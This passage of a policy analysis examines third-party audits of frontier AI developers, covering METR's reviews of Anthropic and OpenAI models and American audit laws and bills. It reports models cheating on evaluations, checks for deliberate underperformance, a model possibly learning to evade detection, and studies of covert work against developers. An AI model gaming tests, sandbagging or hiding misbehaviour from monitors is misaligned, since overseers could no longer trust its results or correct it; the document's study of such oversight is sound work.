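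METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It relied instead on its own test results and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

This verdict does not fit any of the accountants' four opinions well, because the auditor accepted the claim on evidence that the developer had not offered. A hospital that heard only "METR agrees" would not learn this, though it is the more useful half of the finding. METR's reasoning also can't be reused for a new model before its release, because it depends on months of uneventful public use. The developer's own evidence would then have to be much better.

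Outside review of these reports is not routine. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review but had not done so, as Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Three reviewers for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and retrain it for harmful purposes. OpenAI therefore trained malicious versions itself before releasing the model in 2025. It concluded that even these did not reach its safety policy's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

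OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, non-public details of the training data and test set-up, and a one-hour question-and-answer session. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's as adopted, while the table in METR (2025) lists 8. The difference is probably an urgent recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for "High", which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or how it had set them. METR could therefore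 check how OpenAI had run its experiments, but not whether the results fell below the threshold. An accountant following ISAE 3000 should not accept a job on those terms, because the standard requires that readers be able to see the criteria.

The review still improved the tests. One of them, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a wrong score on it could have changed a model's classification. METR asked for further checks, which showed that the version then in use overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also followed METR's recommendation to train the malicious model on more examples of faulty procedures. METR also recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory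 work imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test provided the same information.

OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. SecureBio separately tested a malicious version of the model and found it generally better at biological tasks than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but less reliable than o3.

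OpenAI's three outside reviewers gave it advice rather than verdicts that could be combined, and OpenAI decided which advice to take. This arrangement is especially weak for a model that OpenAI cannot withdraw after release.

### Tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR first used its assurance checklist with OpenAI, while testing GPT-5 before its August 2025 release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

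The public cannot see everything OpenAI promised, because some of it was redacted. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions included details and exact wording from OpenAI's checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said they did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers can guess at the questions from Anthropic's checklist, which METR has described as similar, but they cannot hold OpenAI to answers they have not read.

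OpenAI describes open-ended testing as work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim or assessment about a particular ability. It arranged several outside tests of GPT-5, on subjects such as deception, laboratory work and hacking, which supplemented its own evaluations. An outsider who tests one ability has not checked the company's overall case for releasing the model.

The difference became clearer in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final model, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating:

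- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure;
- about 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It cited other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an auditor whose main test has failed, and who relies instead on the developer's figures, would normally have to consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

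METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. This is somewhat reasonable, since a well-behaved model may only have learned to avoid detection. But if neither good nor bad behaviour in a test is conclusive, the auditor needs other evidence. METR thinks getting that evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

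OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but neither company signed a verdict on the other's safety claims. A competitor has the skills to run such tests and little reason to be lenient, although it also has a commercial interest in the result.

### Who could edit or block publication

METR did all this work for individual developers under non-disclosure agreements, and in each case the developer could review the text before publication. In 2025 METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. In 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. According to METR, the only edit was to make the description of one minor issue less revealing about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was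 under way, which is a useful protection because outsiders could notice if the review never appeared.

OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review, and it asked for one cut. To show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear thresholds, METR had compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. METR removed the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The cut didn't change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence on the point where METR and OpenAI disagreed most.

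When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said it had not designed the project to provide robust accountability. The Sol evaluation came out later without these terms, so they had not become standard.

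Another option is to let the developer redact but have the outsiders state what effect this had. In August 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described six days of work inside OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They state at the start of their post, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They were investigating an incident, but the same statement would be useful at the top of any attestation.

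Apparently, none of these reviews changed METR's conclusions. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about published reports, and it doesn't show whether an auditor who knows a report can be vetoed writes more cautiously from the start.

### Consultants, accountants and the White House accord

Larger firms are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Part of the evaluators' job will be to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and they will have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This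 could lead to real attestations, but the two companies were still working out the details when Anthropic announced the deal.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to helping the developer than to checking it. All four can publish, or are expected to report. Because they are answering different questions, Apollo and Transluce would not necessarily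 disagree if only Apollo found a serious problem.

OpenAI links this work to the White House accord, under which six AI companies have promised independent checks. The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House named no auditors when it announced the date on 3 December, and OpenAI's four evaluators are the best indication so far of who they might be.

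Accounting firms mostly sell services other than attestation of AI developers' safety claims. Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026) describes an expanded range of services for organisations that use AI, including assurance reports, model testing, and advice on designing controls. The announcement mentions no audit of a frontier developer's safety claims. A firm that designed a client's controls and then attested to them would also face the self-review threat.

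### SOC 2 and ISO 42001

AI developers often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the controls a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, reliable processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

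This is a genuine attestation, and the hospital should want one before it sends patient records to a developer. Some of the controls also matter for safety, such as those that protect a model's weights from theft. But the accountant can complete the audit without testing whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same gap because it covers the company's management practices, not the model.

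### Attestations and tests compared

METR's three reviews for Anthropic are attestations, because in each one an outsider checked a named claim and published a verdict. They are a form of what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. The gpt-oss review was also confirmation, but it ended in advice. It was the only one of the seven engagements below in which several outsiders reviewed the same work. No two outside auditors gave verdicts on the same claim in any of the seven.

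| Engagement | Result | Attestation or test? | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Agreed that the risk was low | Attestation | One |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Attestation | One |
| Anthropic's claim about automated research, 2026 | Agreed with the claim, but found the evidence inadequate | Attestation | One |
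| OpenAI's gpt-oss method, 2025 | 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11 | Neither; a review of methods | Three |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | Model unlikely to be deliberately underperforming | Test, supported by the developer's assurances | One; others tested other abilities |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | No robust measurement; judged to be below the "Critical" threshold | Test, with an opinion attached | One |
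| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Test results | Test | One each, a competitor |

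## What do laws and agreements require of auditors?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a frontier AI developer to let an outside auditor check its safety practices, but Illinois has passed one that will from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors much sooner, and a bill in Congress would require more than the Illinois law or these promises. METR has had to negotiate access and the right to publish separately with each developer, and rules like these could settle such terms in advance. The most important terms are who chooses and pays the auditor, how many auditors there must be, who signs what, what happens after an unfavourable verdict, and what the public gets to read.

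### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

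Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four commitments. Each company must run internal controls that monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. It must also bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

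Both phrases give a company a lot of discretion. An evaluator does not have to give a verdict, so a company could keep its promise without obtaining an attestation. And a filter that blocks every request on its list is operating as intended, even if the list is too short.

Under the accord, the company chooses its own outside auditor, and one is enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that problems are fixed. None of the four commitments requires anyone to sign or publish the assessment, so the hospital might learn only that an auditor exists.

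The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters quotes the White House as saying they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

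Under these dates, an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed criteria to check against for a month, and the company could then write standards that fit the controls it already has. The board committee's target date is only a month after the hiring deadline, while even the lightest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale takes a few weeks to a few months. So the committee's first review will probably rest mostly on what the company's own staff tell it.

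Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply, one after a thorough examination and the other after a narrow one by the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do assessments, but the accord's wording supports the objection. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether its steps will become law, but until then a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, risks only embarrassment.

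### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer meets both thresholds, whichever is later.

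The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment or its amount depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean opinion, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. It must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

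That section of the Act requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, but the developer can choose how strict to be on each. It can therefore make its audit easier by promising less or by keeping its promises vague. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brown's account of the missing criteria suggests that these will give little guidance on AI.

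The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which seems to bring some safety claims within the audit. But the ban exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An auditor could therefore find that a claim was wrong but that the developer had complied.

The audit might not cover the claim about cyberattacks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A model that helps a human hacker attack a hospital does not clearly meet any of these conditions.

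The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. There are real security reasons for these restrictions, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend an unfavourable finding that the developer disputes.

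Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The Act entitles the agency and the attorney general only to a redacted version, even if they ask for access to the report.

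An unfavourable report does not stop the developer from releasing a model, but it gives the attorney general evidence of a violation, because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest developer covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may well be the greater deterrent.

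### Disclosure laws and studies

Neither California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (IRMI), requires an audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model and state how far third-party evaluators were involved (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that used none can presumably comply by saying so.

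The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same requirement. It also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it sets no minimum amount of outside testing. Promises in the framework are enforceable. If a developer writes that outsiders will test every major model and then skips one, the attorney general can seek penalties as high as those in Illinois. This makes a developer's promises more credible but, as in Illinois, also rewards vague ones. FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* notes that earlier versions of the bill contemplated third-party audits, an idea legislators later dropped.

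Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also provides for outside evaluators, who should have the "appropriate" access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define.

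Two other states have taken up a different idea, the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The Virginia General Assembly's HB 797, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), orders only a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether such a scheme is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a scheme would cost. If it recommends a scheme, it must also examine licensing and which state agency could run it.

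Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and participating companies get a mark of trust to show customers. Fathom has spent two years developing the independent verification organisation (IVO) model and advocates for it.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

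The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a federal system of IVOs, but it is still a bill, so developers do not have to comply with it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

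The Illinois audit checks only whether a developer follows its framework. The bill adds a check of whether the framework is good enough, and assigns the two checks to different outsiders.

A *large* developer would need a yearly compliance audit. Large developers are frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The terms closely follow those in Illinois, including the lead auditor's signature and the bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on the result. One difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive an unredacted copy of the report.

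A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need both this audit and a licensed IVO. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two checks to grading an essay, where a glance shows whether the student answered the question but judging the argument takes much longer. King supports the bill but points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue. Such a company would count as neither large nor very large, so it would need neither check.

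The bill also widens the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon", so the claim about cyberattacks would be more clearly within its scope than it is in Illinois. The IVO would judge whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it would have to estimate both. Two competent IVOs could agree on the chance of a major cyberattack and still reach opposite verdicts because they valued the benefits differently. The standard also doesn't depend on whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit.

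The developer would choose its own licensed IVO. The ban on result-dependent pay covers only compliance auditors. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could license an applicant only if it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.

### From an IVO's report to an emergency order

An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not hold back a finished report, whereas OpenAI had the right to hold back some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. The IVO's lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, would sign each report to certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The report would also have to describe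 any material limits on the IVO's access.

The deadlines then run from the day the developer receives the report:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
- Within 7 days of getting that reply, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings together with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

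New information might lead the IVO to decide that a favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections have become inadequate, or that the developer has given the Under Secretary a misleading account. The IVO would then have seven days to send a supplemental report, again to both the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have seven days to reply, and the IVO another seven to sign a new opinion. The developer would have to send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

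The public would see less than officials would. The bill requires the developer to publish the regular reports, but not the signed opinions or the supplemental reports, and it exempts the Under Secretary's copies from freedom-of-information requests. Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate, then says in a supplemental report in May that they no longer are. Unless the Under Secretary's rules required more, the hospital could go on reading the March report on the developer's website until the next regular report came out. This seems to be the bill's most serious flaw for anyone who relies on an attestation, and one of the easiest to fix.

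The bill itself requires a developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations but not to follow them, although the Under Secretary would have to set rules for when corrective action becomes mandatory. An unfavourable report would not by itself take a model off the market. A developer that refused access, failed to respond or misrepresented the findings would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum penalty for a single violation.

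An IVO that found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A developer that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison.

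### Licences, immunity and state law

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan for assessing developers was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Neglecting its duties or using obsolete methods would also be grounds for revocation. So would verifying a model that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had failed to make.

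These grounds give an IVO a reason to be cautious, because it could lose its licence for a false pass but not for a false alarm alone. The safest course for an IVO might be to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important warnings hard to find among the trivial ones. But a developer can choose another IVO, which gives IVOs a reason to be lenient, and the bill itself does not limit how often a developer may switch.

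Licensed IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person or their family would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If attackers used a wrongly approved model to destroy the records of hundreds of hospitals, the hospitals could not sue the IVO, however careless its assessment had been. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine, so the main sanction is the loss of their licence.

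Under the bill, states could no longer impose new obligations on the auditing of frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets, so if Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin. Federal compliance audits would start within about a year. The IVO assessments would take longer, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. Illinois has provided for a gentler transition, in which a developer may instead comply with a designated federal law if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

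### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Both companies published policy proposals in the weeks before the FRONTIER Act. According to Fathom, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for qualified independent evaluators. It proposes standards and licensing for these evaluators, pooled funding, and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic would also let the government block or deter a model's release if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk. This threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent catastrophe for an emergency order.

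OpenAI would leave more to the developer than Anthropic would. According to Fathom, OpenAI's blueprint has developers hire their own auditors and gives the government an advisory role, with no power to block a release. The two companies also disagree about the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. OpenAI wants it to set only the method of an audit, while Anthropic wants it to set the safety outcomes. For example, a standard for methods might specify how to measure the share of hacking tasks that a model solves, while a standard for outcomes would also set a limit on that share.

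Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest on separating developers from their auditors. That judgement fits Fathom's preference for licensed IVOs, but the difference is real. OpenAI has been more willing to support existing laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the state laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

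OpenAI's separate guide to third-party evaluations recommends that evaluators test a model together with the tools, memory and budget that people give it. Any of these schemes could do the same.

Anthropic does not yet follow its own proposal. It will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators rather than through a pooled fund. This may be because no such fund exists and a single company cannot easily create one, which is a reason to put the requirement into law.

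### One auditor and one signature

None of the American laws, the accord or the FRONTIER Act requires two auditors to judge the same claim, and none has a rule for combining conflicting verdicts.

| Instrument | Who chooses and pays | Auditors needed | Signature | After an unfavourable verdict | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | One auditor or evaluator | None required | Board committee must see that problems get fixed; no penalty | Nothing required |
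| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developer; pay cannot depend on the result | One | Lead auditor certifies the results | No automatic effect; possible penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | No audit required | None | None | Not applicable | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | Study only | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
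| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developer; pay cannot depend on the result | One | Lead auditor certifies the results | No automatic effect; possible penalties of up to $1 million a day | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | One | IVO's lead official signs each report and opinion | Developer must respond; imminent risks go to the Secretary of Commerce | Summary and redacted copy of regular reports |

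The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing for a second opinion. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and could presumably assign it to a different IVO. The bill does not settle which verdict would then prevail. It also provides for expert panels, but they would advise the Under Secretary on IVOs' licences, not judge developers.

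An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It would remain responsible for the whole, and only its lead official would have to sign. If a subcontractor that had tested the model's hacking ability disagreed with the overall conclusion, the bill would not guarantee that the disagreement appeared in the report.

A very large developer would have both a compliance auditor and an IVO, and their verdicts could differ without either being wrong. Suppose the developer's framework says it will test each new model on ten hacking tasks. The auditor could certify that the developer ran those tests, while the IVO reports that ten tasks are far too few. A hospital that saw only the auditor's certification would wrongly conclude that the testing was adequate.

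## Does being hired and paid by the developer bias auditors?

The White House accord, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all let an AI developer choose its own auditor, with the developer expected to pay. Most companies buy their financial audits this way, which is known as the auditee-pays model. In some industries it has made auditors much less truthful. Nobody has shown that it has done so in AI, but nobody has rechecked AI auditors' verdicts the way researchers rechecked pollution auditors' readings in India.

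### How the arrangement could affect a verdict

The simplest problem is that a developer that can read auditors' past reports can choose one who requires little evidence before approving a claim. Lenient auditors will then get more work than strict ones, even if all of them write exactly what they believe.

An auditor hired by a developer may want to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The Illinois ban on pay that depends on the result does not remove the incentive to seek repeat business.

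An auditor that takes no money from developers can still be biased by its need for access. METR needs developers to let it test unreleased models, and it gets free use of released ones. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its Frontier Risk Report, for which it offered participants a "silent exit option". If this let a company drop out without public notice, as the name suggests, readers cannot know whether another company took part and left because it disliked the findings.

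Some auditors also sell their clients other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and, according to the paper, ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Accenture has a possible conflict of the same kind. It supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators and, under a separate arrangement, promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. A critical report could make those tools harder to sell. NPR points out that the press releases about the evaluators did not mention this.

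Owning shares in a developer or hoping to work for one later can also bias auditors. Many people who know how to test frontier models used to work for the developers, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that these former employees may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at two of them. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with AI company staff.

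Excluding everyone with such ties would be hard. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. Brundage and colleagues would instead require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between developers and auditors.

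An auditor may not notice these influences. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, an auditor's sincere belief that it is objective is weak evidence that it is.

A developer can also weaken an audit by setting its terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under the AEF-1 standard, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so it favours the developer even if the testers are scrupulous.

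### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means approaching several auditors, or replacing one, to obtain a favourable verdict. Suppose that a developer's claim about cyberattacks is false, and that any auditor who checks it has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20 per cent chance of a false pass. But suppose the developer can ask up to five auditors in turn, stop when one approves, and show the hospital only that report. It will then fail only if all five find the problem. If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance of a false pass is

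1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67 per cent. The rate of false passes has more than tripled, although every auditor is honest and no more lenient than the others. Better auditors would help, but not enough. If each auditor wrongly passed only 5 per cent of false claims, a developer that could ask five would still succeed 23 per cent of the time.

Shopping would also be cheap for a large developer. In the original example, the developer would need 3.4 audits on average, which would cost between $1 million and $2 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the lightest kind. It could spend even less by asking auditors about their methods before hiring any, and avoiding the strict ones. Shopping is less useful when auditors share a blind spot. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would all miss the problem or all find it, so the developer would gain nothing by asking more than one.

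A favourable report is weaker evidence for the hospital if the developer could have asked several auditors and hidden the failures. Suppose an auditor passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and the hospital initially thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true. If the developer could ask only one auditor, a pass reduces the chance that the claim is false to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18 per cent. If the developer could have asked up to five and hidden the failures, a pass reduces it only to 40 per cent, because most developers with false claims could also have obtained at least one pass.

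Now suppose the developer must disclose every auditor it engaged and what each one concluded. The hospital can then do much better:

| Auditors who rejected the claim before one approved it | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 93% |
| Three or four | More than 99% |

A claim that seems probably true can therefore become probably false once a single hidden rejection is counted. Disclosure also benefits honest developers, since nine in ten of those with true claims would pass at the first attempt and could prove they had. But the rule would have to cover unfinished audits, or a developer could cancel the contract as soon as it saw a bad draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

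### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The main defence of the auditee-pays model is that an auditor's reputation is its most valuable asset, since a developer has little reason to pay for an opinion that nobody believes. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by misreporting for one of them, and so is more likely to be honest.

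Suppose an auditor has *N* equally valuable clients. It will lose one client if it rejects a claim, and all of them if anyone exposes a false pass. A false pass is therefore profitable only if the chance of exposure is less than 1/*N*. An auditor with 100 clients should be honest if that chance is above 1 per cent, but for an auditor with three clients it must be above 33 per cent. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that specialises in frontier developers cannot have many clients.

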